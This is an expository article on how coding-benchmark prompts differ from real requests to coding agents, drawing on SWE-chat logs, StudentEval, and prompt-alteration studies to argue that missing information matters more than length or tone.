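# Benchmark Prompts and Real User Requests in Code Generation: Length, Vagueness and Conversational Wording

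## How benchmark prompts and real requests are written

Researchers compare language models on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks. Each task has a benchmark prompt that describes what some code should do. The model writes the code, and automatic checks decide whether it works. Some prompts are written or edited for the test, and others are copied from a bug tracker, a public list where people report faults in a piece of software. Real user requests, which people type when they use the same models for their own work, are usually shorter and more casual and leave more unsaid. Companies and programmers choose models partly by benchmark scores, so it matters whether models that do well on benchmark prompts also do well on real requests.

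### How a benchmark grades code

OpenAI's HumanEval is one of the simplest coding benchmarks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, who introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), wrote its 164 small problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to existing exercises were easy to find. Each prompt contains the first line of a Python function, which gives its name and inputs, followed by a docstring, a comment that explains what the function should return. The model writes the rest of the function. The grader then runs it on an average of 7.7 tests per problem, each of which checks the output for a particular input.

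Earlier work had mostly compared the text of the model's code with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues dropped that method because many different programs can do the same job, and they showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference text more closely than right ones. Their pass@1 score estimates a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If a model writes *n* solutions to a problem and *c* of them pass all the tests, the estimate for that problem is *c*/*n*, and pass@1 is the average of these estimates over all the problems.

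Working programmers seldom write isolated functions, so Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from whole software projects. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept as tasks the 2,294 changes that made at least one failing test pass.

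The task's reference solution is the change the developers made. On average it edits 33 lines in one or two files, in a project of thousands of files. The system under test is now a coding agent, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code. It gets the issue text and the project as it stood before the change, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of these hidden tests. Some fail before the reference solution is applied and pass afterwards, so they check whether the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after, so they check that nothing else broke. The resolution rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes all the tests in both groups.

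The best model in the 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By September 2026 the best rate on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened, was 97%, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). The grading still works the same way. In HumanEval the same team wrote the descriptions and the tests. In SWE-bench somebody wrote the description before anyone had fixed the problem, and a developer later wrote the tests for a particular fix, so the tests may check things the description doesn't mention.

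### Where the descriptions come from

Some benchmark prompts are short. One docstring in HumanEval consists of two worked examples and the sentence "Return list with elements incremented by 1." *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) reports an average of about 68 words per problem in HumanEval and only 26 in MBPP, a set of crowd-sourced Python exercises. MBPP's short prompts caused trouble, and its creators had to put together a cleaned subset to remove ambiguities, according to *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024).

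Problems from programming competitions are much more detailed. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from contest and practice sites, with an average text of 293 words. They contrasted these with an older dataset of Java code whose comments averaged 14.7 words, such as "Convert mixed case to underscores", and often described the task incompletely. Jain and colleagues later collected 511 newer problems from three contest sites. A contest problem has a prose description, explicit limits on the input values, several sample inputs with their outputs, and a specification of the format. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) point out that these parts overlap, so a reader can often find the same fact in two places.

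Contest texts have to be this complete because a contest works like a benchmark. Thousands of people read the same text, hidden tests check their programs, and unclear wording is soon noticed. Jain and colleagues also left out problems with several correct answers, which don't suit grading by fixed inputs and outputs. Their benchmark should therefore rarely accept only one of two reasonable programs.

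SWE-bench and its successors draw on GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests written for a project's developers. A project can set up a form for these reports, and GitHub's *Creating an issue template for your repository* suggests including the expected and actual behaviour, the steps that reproduce the problem, and the software version. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed developers and users of Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla and received 466 responses. Most developers found steps to reproduce, test cases and stack traces (printed lists of the function calls that led to a crash) helpful, but people also found these the hardest items to supply.

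OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a SWE-bench issue about pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue has separate headings for a code example, the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and the version. Not all issues are as orderly, and some leave out things that the tests check, which is why the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) add a list of requirements and interface details.

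Whether issues count as long depends on what they are compared with. Jimenez and colleagues measured an average of 195 words and a maximum of 4,477. They call the issues "typically long and detailed" in one passage and "usually short" in another, which compares them with the code that the model must search.

### What people type to an assistant

Someone working with a coding agent can explain less than someone filing an issue, because the agent can read the project and the person can see the result and reply to it. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026), which builds tests from the requests of engineers at Meta, contrasts issues written for human developers with the "informal, underspecified requests" that people type to an assistant. In one of its examples, an engineer complains that "the power search filter is not working properly" and tells the agent to look at a certain file and make the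 filter work the same way. A stranger would not know what power search is, but an agent with access to the code can find out. Engineers at Meta also refer to earlier code changes by number and to in-house tools by name, without explaining either.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected logs of coding-agent sessions from public projects. In a session, the person types a request and the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and answers. The person then types again, often to correct something. Baumann and colleagues note that current benchmarks instead give complete instructions up front. A person who expects a result in a few minutes has less reason to spell everything out than someone who reports a bug to volunteers and may wait a week for an answer.

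### One invented bug in several wordings

The following case is invented. A program has a button that exports a table to a CSV file, a plain text file with one line per row and, on the first line, the column names (the header row). When the table has no rows, the export crashes. Somebody files this issue:

> Export crashes when the table is empty
>
> Steps to reproduce: create a table with the columns Name and Date, add no rows, click Export to CSV.
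>
> Version: 4.2.1 on Windows 11.
>
> Error: IndexError: list index out of range (export.py, line 88).
>
> Expected result: a CSV file that contains only the header row.

To a coding agent the same person might type: "export dies on an empty table, fix".

An agent with only the short request finds the line in the export code that fetches the first row without checking that there is one. It adds a check, so the program now writes an empty file when there are no rows. This stops the crash and is a sensible reading of the request. But the developer who fixed the bug chose to keep the header, and the hidden test checks for "Name,Date" on the first line of the exported file. The agent's code fails the test and gets no credit for the task.

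Real issues can also omit details that the tests check. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, in which a user reports that the code ignores a certain setting and ends by wondering whether they have missed something. The hidden test passes only if the program issues a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is due to be removed) with one exact wording. The developers settled on that wording in a discussion that the agent can't see.

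A few more invented wordings of the same bug show why it would be hasty to blame the failure in the invented case on the request being short or sloppy.

| Wording | Words | Expected result | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full issue above | 52 | stated | formal |
| "export dies on an empty table, fix" | 7 | missing | casual |
| "export dies on an empty table, should just write the header row, fix" | 13 | stated | casual |
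| "When a table contains no rows, the export function terminates with an error. Please correct this behaviour." | 17 | missing | formal |
| "export thing breaks when there's nothing in it, should still give the top bit" | 14 | stated in vague words | casual |

The casual 13-word request contains the information the agent needs to pass the test, but the polite 17-word request does not. Length is the easiest property to measure, but it can mislead because it often correlates with the others. The deciding property here is information content, the facts and requirements that a request states, whatever its wording. A request is underspecified if it leaves out a requirement, so that several different programs would fit it. The last request in the table is vague instead, meaning that it uses imprecise words where a precise one exists. "The top bit" probably means the header row, though it could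 mean a title.

Akli and colleagues kept these faults separate when they altered benchmark prompts. For vagueness, they replaced precise words with broader ones, such as "sort" with "arrange". For underspecification, they deleted a single requirement. One HumanEval exercise requires a function that inserts a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. In the altered version, the number only had to go "into" the list, but the worked example remained, so a careful reader could still recover the rule. They treated typing errors and broken formatting as a separate kind of change because these affect a text's form without removing any of its content.

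Style is a request's tone, sentence type and polish, apart from the information it contains. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) classify style by formality, whether the text consists of statements or commands, how certain the writer sounds, and whose perspective the text takes. They classify information separately. In their scheme, the header-only file would be "desired behaviour", the crash the "problem statement" and the Windows version "environment information". On the same tasks, their user-like prompts lowered resolution rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models.

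Context that the writer takes for granted is harder to see in the text of a request. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the input in SWE-bench as what a project's maintainer would see, namely the issue and the code. In the invented case, the code might show whether an empty table should have a header. The program's spreadsheet export might already write one, or its import function might reject any file without one. An agent that read this code before editing would then have good reason to choose the header, and the seven-word request would be less underspecified than it looks. In the scikit-learn case, an agent could not have found the exact text of the warning by reading the project, though a maintainer could at least have asked what it should say.

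### What an unstated choice costs

Suppose an agent solves all of 100 tasks when it gets full issues, but in 20 of them the short request omits a choice that the hidden tests check, as with the header row. If the agent guesses right half the time, it fails 20 × 0.5 = 10 tasks, and its resolution rate falls by 10 percentage points. The loss is smaller if the agent would have failed some of the 20 anyway. If it solves only 12 of them with full issues, the same guessing lowers its rate by 6 points. If it solves all 20 with full issues, but searches the project and picks the developers' choice four times in five, its rate falls by only 4 points.

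The agent is no worse at programming in this calculation, and the length and tone of the request don't affect the result. Some of the ten failures may not bother anyone. Some users would be happy with an empty file, and others would type "with the header please" and have it a minute later, which a benchmark that grades a single answer doesn't measure.

This raises two questions. The first is how much of the change in score, when a real user request replaces a benchmark prompt, comes from missing information rather than from length, vague words or a casual tone. The second is which prompts a benchmark should use. The full issue makes the header test fair, but few people would type it to an assistant. The seven-word request is closer to what people type, but grading it means either failing agents whose guess differs from the developers' or accepting more than one sensible result.

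## SWE-chat: what developers type to coding agents

Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University present SWE-chat as the first large collection of real user requests to coding agents. It contains whole sessions, so a reader can follow a request from its first wording through later corrections to the resulting code.

### Where the logs come from

The logs come from Entire, an open-source tool that developers install to record their work with coding agents. Once turned on, it saves a transcript of each session, including the person's prompts, the agent's replies and the commands the agent ran. It links the transcript to the resulting commits (saved sets of code changes) and records whether the person or the agent wrote each line. The transcripts go into a separate branch of the project's repository, the shared store that holds its code and history. If the repository is public, anyone can read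 them.

Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with such a branch and download the transcripts if the licence allows redistribution. They remove names, email addresses and access keys. They don't collect images, so a message sent with a screenshot lacks context in the dataset that the agent had.

The dataset keeps growing, so its figures depend on the version. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts, or about 13 per session, from 589 people and over 700 repositories. In the first release, from April 2026, Baumann and colleagues listed 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories. Some results also changed a good deal. For example, the share of agent-written code that survived into people's commits was 44% in April and 59% in September.

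### What people ask for

A language model sorted the prompts by their main purpose. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts. Git operations made up 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. Reorganising code, writing tests and connecting systems made up about 13% combined.

The model labeled the remaining 31.5% "other". It was given each prompt without the surrounding conversation, so it could not classify messages that only make sense as replies. For instance, "yes, the second one" (an invented example) could be an instruction to write code or a choice between two explanations. The shares of the named purposes are therefore probably too low.

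The mix of requests in SWE-chat differs from that of a benchmark. HumanEval and SWE-bench test writing new code and fixing bugs, which together make up about a quarter of the prompts in SWE-chat. In 25% of the sessions, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining code, finding a bug or handling git.

### Nitpickers, vague requesters and mind changers

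Baumann and colleagues also had a model sort the sessions by how the user behaved. An expert nitpicker keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. A vague requester gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. A mind changer changes the goal partway through. One such user asked the agent to hide a command in a program and later decided to remove the command altogether.

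Nitpickers are the most common type. They account for 36.7% of sessions even where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, so people who let an agent write nearly all their code still care about the details. Mind changers account for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others. People also varied between sessions, and a person's most frequent type matched the type of their individual sessions 74.5% of the time.

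*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) has already borrowed from these types. Its simulated user, a model that plays the person during a test, imitates an expert nitpicker who writes short, casual and direct messages. Under the labelling rules, however, the labelling model should choose "vague requester" when a user writes mostly short commands, confirmations or picks from a list of options. A short command can be exact, like the casual 13-word request to fix the empty-table export. A developer who typed only messages like that might be labelled vague, so the figures for the two types are a weak guide to how much information people leave out.

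### What the 50% pushback figure counts

The most quoted number from SWE-chat is that users push back in 50% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, the user's next message was a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. In another 4.5%, the user interrupted the agent before it finished. Both figures come only from sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the abstract for the April release, Baumann and colleagues gave 44% for all pushback. Within the later version, the rate stays fairly stable from January to September, so the higher figure probably isn't just due to users becoming harder to please.

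The instructions for the labelling model include sample messages that the researchers chose to illustrate each category. These samples show how much a message can depend on the rest of the session.

| Sample message | Label | What the words alone leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "now add a login page" | no pushback | how people sign in, and where the program stores accounts |
| "change the button color to blue" | no pushback | which button, and which blue |
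| "this still doesn't work" | failure report | what the person tried, and what happened |
| "put it back the way it was" | rejection | how many of the earlier changes to undo |
| "actually the API uses POST not GET" | correction | very little, if the session concerns one API |

The last message is short, casual and precise, because POST and GET are two kinds of request that a program can send to a server. The agent can work out what most of the others mean from the conversation or the code. The login page is an exception, because the project may contain nothing that specifies how people should sign in.

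Half of all turns sounds like a very high failure rate, but pushback isn't the same as failure. A user who types "on second thought, skip the tests" has changed their mind, and the rules count that as a correction. Nor would a fuller first request always have helped. Four logged sessions show how the causes differ:

- A user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, apparently because nothing was missing from it.
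- An agent overlooked a data field that was already available. The user had to point it out, although the agent could have found it.
- An agent reported a successful fix. The user saw that the feature was still broken and sent a screenshot.
- The user who first hid a command and then removed it could not have described the final goal at the start.

Pushback therefore doesn't measure how often requests are underspecified, but it does show that people expect to go back and forth. The median turn in a Claude Code session lasts about 20 seconds, so users can quickly add a missing detail afterwards. The agent seldom asks for one, since it stops with a question in only about 3% of turns. Most sessions still end reasonably well. A model that scored them from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% a score of at least 50.

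### How reliable the labels are

Two of the researchers worked out labelling rules together on 10 examples. They then labelled 90 more separately, compared their answers and settled the disagreements. This gave them 100 agreed labels for each task, which they used to test around ten models with several wordings of the instructions.

Raw agreement can be high by chance, particularly when there are few categories, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the share of items two people agree on and *e* is the share they would agree on by chance. It equals 1 when they agree perfectly. The two researchers agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94.4% of cases, and chance would have produced about 50%, so kappa is about 0.444/0.5, or 0.89.

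| Label | Agreement between the two people | Kappa | Chosen model's match with the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the prompt | 76% | 0.71 | 76% |
| Kind of pushback | 89% | 0.83 | 67% |
| Pushback, yes or no | 94% | 0.89 | 79% |
| User type | 79% | 0.66 | 69% |

The model falls furthest short of the people on the pushback labels. To label one message, the model has to read the whole session up to that point, which is expensive over 229,000 prompts. Baumann and colleagues therefore used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of GPT-5.4, which scored 83% on the yes-or-no question. They chose and evaluated the models on the same 100 examples, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

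The labelling is 79% accurate, so the true share could be well above or below 45.7%. If false alarms and misses cancel out, the figure is about right. If all the errors were false alarms, the true share would be about 25%, and if they were all misses, it would be about 67%. Neither extreme is likely, but labelling errors could easily produce a difference of a few points between two groups of sessions. Baumann and colleagues themselves warn against taking the labels at face value.

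### Prompts for whole programs

SWE-chat doesn't record what developers had in mind before typing, so nobody can compare a request with everything the developer wanted. A small laboratory study, *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025), comes closer because its participants read a description of each task before writing their own prompts. Eight graduate students and eight professional developers each did three tasks, such as building a calculator or extending an existing program. They used GitHub Copilot or GPT-Engineer, two tools that could generate or edit a whole project.

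Of the 48 prompts, 47 described what the program should do, 23 described the screen, and 23 described how the user would move through the program. Only 9 covered errors, 6 covered how to divide the code into files, and 3 gave an example that could serve as a test. Most participants left the architecture to the tool.

One participant asked for a chat page and said that "in the middle of the page will be a large box" for the messages, with a check box to show which user was talking. The quoted description doesn't specify whether messages should remain after the page reloads. Another wrote "Create a to-do list for the tasks I need to do in March" and wanted finished tasks marked, which could describe a web page, a phone app or a terminal program. A third wanted a calculator operation that "calculates the first number to the power of the second number". This request is the most precise of the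 three, but it omits what to show for zero to the power of minus one, which is undefined.

A user can see a missing button at once, but may not notice for months that the program loses its data. Hidden tests often check details like data storage, which a person who thinks in terms of screens has little reason to mention.

Participants rated the results at 2.8 out of 5 on average. Ratings had almost no correlation with a high level of detail (0.09). Prompts phrased as commands scored slightly better than those in other tones (0.31), and prompts with technical guidance, such as which library to use, scored worse (−0.37). Eibl and colleagues suggest that models respond better to clear commands because their training examples look like that. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested 18 features on 48 prompts, so about one correlation would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.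 People who name a library may also judge the code more strictly. GPT-Engineer ran on GPT-3.5, which is now years out of date, so the ratings are weak evidence about current agents. The participants' habit of describing screens and behaviour is probably more relevant today.

### How far SWE-chat generalises

Everyone in SWE-chat chose to install a new logging tool and publish their transcripts. They are early adopters, and they may word their messages more carefully because they know strangers can read them. In the April release, just under a fifth of the sessions came from Entire's own repository. The data doesn't include private company code, where people may leave even more unsaid, as the engineers at Meta do. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so some of the habits it shows may be specific to that tool. The data also can't be used to rank agents, because only one system answered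 each prompt and different systems got different requests.

Failed sessions are also missing, because a developer who discards everything the agent did usually doesn't commit the log. The average success score in SWE-chat is 73.2. Baumann and colleagues estimate that it would be 65.9 if these missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, and 51.2 if they made up 30%. Some of them may have started with requests that gave the agent too little information, in which case SWE-chat understates how much leaving out information hurts the results.

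People didn't type all the "user prompts" in SWE-chat. Of the 1,589 opening requests in the April release that asked for new code or debugging, Kim and colleagues discarded 871. A model had written 542 of these, nearly all of them plans that Claude Code had produced. In another 273, a tool had inserted its own text. The rest were mostly templates of unknown origin or bare links. An average over all the opening prompts would therefore describe machine writing as much as human writing. Later messages in a session are more likely to be typed by hand, though nobody has checked them in the same way. The 718 remaining requests, which Kim and colleagues compared with benchmark descriptions, average 1,427 characters, or very roughly 250 words. Casual requests therefore aren't always short, though pasted error messages may account for some of that length.

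The largest difficulty for a benchmark is that many common requests have no hidden tests. If a developer asks how a program handles passwords, the answer changes no code that a test could run, so only the developer can judge whether it is correct and clear. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned real sessions into gradable tasks and got 48 from the 5,851 sessions in the April release, less than 1%. Its conditions were deliberately strict, so many of the rejected sessions might be gradable with more work. But its filters removed sessions that contained only discussion or reading, and those whose main result lay outside the code, such as managing pull requests. Such filters exclude explanations and git work the most, and these are the two most common specific purposes in SWE-chat. A benchmark can therefore use verbatim prompts from real sessions and still leave out much of what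 people ask for.

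## StudentEval, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench: small exercises described in different ways

SWE-chat doesn't record everything its users wanted, but the tests for a small exercise define in advance what the program should do. Researchers can therefore give a model several descriptions of the same exercise and see how its score changes.

### Eighty beginners describe 48 exercises

*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected function descriptions from 80 students at three American universities and colleges who had finished only one Python course. A web page showed each student a function's name, its inputs and a few tests, but no description to copy. The student typed a description, and Codex, an OpenAI model then among the strongest, wrote the function without seeing the tests. The page then showed which tests had failed, and the student could try again or move on.

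StudentEval has 1,749 prompts for 48 exercises, with at least 14 for each. HumanEval has only one prompt per exercise, so a model may fail there because of a single awkward phrase. The StudentEval exercises are easy, and most come from first-year course material. Codex wrote a working function for every exercise from an expert's description. When it got only the function's name and inputs, about 5% of its attempts passed.

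One exercise asks for code that turns a list of numbers into a list of strings. The numbers 0 to 25 stand for A to Z, and −1 marks a break, so [0, −1, 1, −1, 2] becomes ['A', 'B', 'C']. One student told the model to build a single string, add a space for each −1 and split the string at the spaces. The model's code passed in 80% of attempts. Another student wrote that at −1 the function should "create a new string and add it to the list", and none of the attempts passed. This prompt doesn't say that the next letters belong in the new string, though a person could probably guess it.

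Many of these prompts are as short as a casual request to an assistant, and their length has little to do with their quality. First attempts averaged 28.8 words both when Codex's code passed and when it failed. Among students who needed several attempts, the final prompt averaged 37.8 words if it worked and 35.9 if the student gave up.

Luck also played a part. One prompt that worked at the first attempt said to capitalise every other letter of each word, starting with the first letter in words of odd length and the second in words of even length. An open model called StarCoderBase wrote at least seven functions from this seemingly clear prompt, each behaving differently. The prompt doesn't specify whether the remaining letters should become lower case or stay as they are, which may explain some of the variety.

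In the final version of *StudentEval* (2024), the same team removed 74 failed prompts whose writers seemed to have misunderstood the exercise, and tested 12 models on the rest. The strongest, Code Llama 34B, passed 74% of the time on students' first prompts that had worked with Codex and 13% on those that had not. So prompts that failed with Codex usually failed with the other models too.

The ranking of the models also changed with the kind of prompt. Phi-1, a small model trained on textbook-like material, scored 51% on HumanEval, close to Code Llama 34B's 53%. On prompts that students had got to work after several attempts, Phi-1 scored 36% and Code Llama 65%.

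### Missing facts or the wrong words

The 2023 analysis found that prompts containing "return" did better than others, as did prompts containing "list". This could mean that the right technical words help the model, or that students who know these words tend to include more of the necessary facts. Teachers and students had often blamed vocabulary, which would be fairly easy to teach.

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested both explanations on the StudentEval prompts. To test vocabulary, they marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as strings, lists and loops, in 953 first and last attempts. They then replaced these references with other terms that students use and kept the rest of the prompt the same. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". Three models wrote 200 programs for each version.

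Replacing an unusual term with the standard one produced no reliable improvement for any concept. Replacing the standard term with an unusual one sometimes lowered the pass rate, though usually only a little. The largest drops came when "set" replaced "list", probably because a set is a different data type in Python. All three models also did worse when "print" or "display" replaced "return". A function that only prints its result doesn't return it to the code that called it, so the tests fail. These swaps changed the information in the prompt as well as its style. Kim and colleagues likewise found that style alone has little effect on repository tasks.

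To test the other explanation, Lucchetti and colleagues listed the facts that a good prompt for each exercise should contain, which they call clues. In one exercise, students had to describe a function that adds up a grocery bill with sales tax. One student wrote that the function should multiply the second and third items of each entry, add the results, and multiply the sum by the tax rate plus 1. For six boxes of eggs at 0.99, one carton of milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50, the goods cost 14.43. With 7% tax the bill is 15.4401, but the correct answer in the test is 15.44. The student noticed this and added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

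When a student's last prompt for an exercise contained all the clues, it succeeded 90% of the time. When at least one was missing, the figure was 29%. Codex had written those programs, so the researchers ran the final prompts again on newer models:

| Model | Pass@1, all clues present | Pass@1, at least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

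GPT-4o still lost 40 points, but it filled in far more of the missing information than the Llama models did. It may have inferred some clues from function and input names such as "total_bill" and "sales_tax".

This comparison is less rigorous than the word swaps because nobody removed clues on purpose. Students who leave out a clue may also write worse prompts in other ways. The researchers also built the lists of clues partly from what successful prompts contained, so some link between clues and success was to be expected. Their explanation is supported, though, by what students did when they got stuck. About two thirds of the edits made by stuck students only reworded facts already in the prompt. Of the 44 attempts that got a student unstuck, 33 added a clue or more detail, and only 7 made a trivial change.

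A few complete prompts failed anyway. One asked for the total mass of the planets in a table that also held other bodies. The table was named "planets", and the model's code checked whether each body was in the table, which is always true, instead of whether it was a planet.

### From a bare function name to full instructions

The students chose what to include, so their prompts can't show how much detail is enough. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, varied the amount of detail with a method they call PartialOrderEval. GPT-4.1 read the reference solution of each exercise and described it step by step. The researchers then edited or regenerated these descriptions until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a mid-sized open model, could solve every exercise from them at least 80% of the time. The prompts range from the function's name and inputs with no description to these full descriptions.

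In between are 39 more prompts per exercise, which the researchers made in three ways. They had a model summarise the full description with word limits from 10 to 200, kept a random share of its paragraphs, or cut out a block of sentences. Each series is ordered by detail. Overall, the order is only partial, because a 50-word summary cannot be ranked against a description that has lost two fifths of its paragraphs.

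On HumanEval, most of the gain came from the first 50 words of description. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B passed 28% of the exercises with no description, 80% with 50 words and 86% with 100, about its score on the original prompts. It reached 92% with 200 words but fell to 86% with the full description. Zi and colleagues suspect that very long prompts repeat themselves and distract the model, but the drop is only about ten exercises.

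The study also used ParEval, a set of C++ exercises in scientific computing. In the harder half, the program must split its work between several processor cores. The same model passed 48% of these exercises with no description, probably because names like "prefixSum" already identify a standard task. It passed 67% with the original prompts, 80% with 200-word summaries and 97% with the full descriptions. So the model was able to solve some of the exercises it failed with the original prompts.

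The full descriptions came from the solution, and the researchers had adjusted them until this same model did well. The 97% therefore shows how the model performs when someone who already has the answer describes the task. People who ask an assistant for code seldom have the answer already.

To find out which details mattered, Zi and colleagues had another model label the contents of the summaries. Nearly all of them, even the shortest, included the goal of the task. Five kinds of detail became much more common as the summaries grew:

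- the function's main behaviour
- the format of the input
- the format of the output
- edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list
- a step-by-step breakdown of the solution

The names of algorithms and data structures became only slightly more common. Zi and colleagues conclude that formats, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns probably help most. But all five kinds became more common together, and nobody added or removed them one at a time, so the data can't show how much each contributes.

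The step-by-step breakdown also differs from the others because it makes a program easier to write without changing what it must do. A format or an edge case narrows down which programs are correct, as the header row in the file for an empty table does in the invented export case. A strong model may need less help with the steps, but it can't work out the developers' choice about the header row through programming skill alone.

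### Changing the form and keeping the facts

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to change only the form of a prompt. They applied more than 30 automatic changes to HumanEval and MBPP, which added typing errors, replaced words with synonyms, translated descriptions into German and back, and renamed functions. Their main score gives a model credit for an exercise only if it solves several altered versions of it. A person sends just one version, so this score understates how often a typical user would get working code. They also counted the exercises that a model solved only after the change, and treated these as another sign that the model was unstable.

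Random changes can produce text that nobody would type. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore surveyed 52 people who use models to write code about which of 25 kinds of change might happen in practice. Eighteen passed, including dropped letters, missing articles, and questions in place of commands. Most respondents rejected thoroughly scrambled words. The researchers then applied the 18 kinds to the same two benchmarks and tested six open models. Performance fell by 4.8% to 6.1% on average and by up to 21.2%. In one example, StarCoder wrote a correct program to count the distinct characters in a text regardless of case, but when the word "it" appeared twice in a row in the prompt, its program ignored the rule about case.

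These six models had at most 16 billion parameters and are now old. Stronger models are less affected by this sort of noise. Akli and colleagues found that typing and formatting errors lowered ten models' HumanEval scores by an average of 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing and GPT-5-mini lost 3 points.

### The same alterations on richer prompts

Akli and colleagues suspected that the earlier results depended on the benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP describe each exercise briefly, so damaging one phrase may remove a fact stated nowhere else. To test this, Akli's team made the same kinds of changes to HumanEval's 164 exercises and to 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues started.

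GPT-5-mini made three altered versions of almost every description, which gave 3,651 prompts. One version used vaguer words, one lacked a single requirement, and one contained typing and formatting errors. Another model and three of the researchers checked the altered prompts. Most looked natural, but only 61% of the contest problems with a missing requirement read like something a developer might write. The ten models tested ranged from CodeLlama-7B to Claude Sonnet 4. Each wrote one program per prompt and always chose the most likely next token, so a repeat would give the same programs.

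For each model, the researchers counted how many exercises went from passing to failing when the prompt was altered, and how many went from failing to passing.

| Alteration | Benchmark | Average change in pass@1 | Newly passing, per model | Newly failing, per model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | HumanEval | −7.1 points | 7.9 | 19.5 | 0.40 |
| Vaguer words | LiveCodeBench | −0.2 points | 41.1 | 43.0 | 0.99 |
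| One requirement removed | HumanEval | −11.8 points | 4.7 | 24.0 | 0.20 |
| One requirement removed | LiveCodeBench | −0.9 points | 29.4 | 38.7 | 0.89 |

On HumanEval, vaguer wording caused about five new failures for every two new successes. On LiveCodeBench, it changed each model's result on about 84 problems, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the score hardly changed.

The average ratios of gains to losses make the results look slightly better than they were. Akli and colleagues averaged the ratios of the ten models, so a weak model with few changes counts as much as a strong one with many. When a requirement was missing, for instance, StarCoder2 solved 24 new problems and failed 12 it had solved before, so its ratio of 2.00 raises the average. For a missing requirement on LiveCodeBench, the average ratio is 0.89, but dividing all the gains by all the losses gives 0.76.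 GPT-5-mini lost 4 points in this test, the most of any model.

### Why repeated facts protect a prompt

Akli and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one of which is repetition. The parts of a contest problem overlap, so when a fact is missing from one part, a model can often find it in another.

In one LiveCodeBench problem, the program must find the smallest possible sum of a list of *n* distinct positive whole numbers in which no two different elements add up to *k*. The altered version omits the words "distinct positive". Read literally, it has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum as small as you like. But it keeps the samples, and one gives the answer 18 for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4. Five ones would add up to 5, so repeated numbers can't be allowed. The list 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 adds up to 18 and leaves out 3, which would make 4 together with 1. A reader can therefore work out both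 missing words from this one sample.

The researchers also measured the models' attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of a text affects the next output. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of attention fell on the description, while on LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the format section and the samples, which the alterations usually left intact. These figures fit the explanation, though attention is only a rough guide to what a model relies on.

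Repetition probably explains only part of the contrast, because the deleted requirements also differ between the benchmarks. HumanEval descriptions contain few unnecessary words, so a deletion often removes part of what the function must do. Contest problems also contain many limits such as "at most 100,000 numbers", which tell a programmer how fast the program must be. Deleting one of those may not change the correct answer. In 20 of the 27 LiveCodeBench problems that at least two models solved only after a deletion, the missing text was a limit on size or value.

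The effect of altering a prompt also depends on how much room the model has to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 solved all but seven of the original HumanEval exercises, so an altered prompt could hardly raise its score. On LiveCodeBench it failed about half the problems, so it could improve much more. Room for improvement can't explain everything, though. CodeLlama-7B failed most of HumanEval, yet vaguer wording made it fail 24 exercises it had solved before and solve 11 it had failed.

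The HumanEval result is probably the more relevant of the two to real requests. A request like "export dies on an empty table, fix" has no samples or format section, so any fact missing from the wording is missing from the prompt. A coding agent can sometimes find that fact in the project's code, much as a model can find it in the samples of a contest problem. Neither benchmark includes a project to search, so this experiment can't show how often that works.

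### A deleted line and a better program

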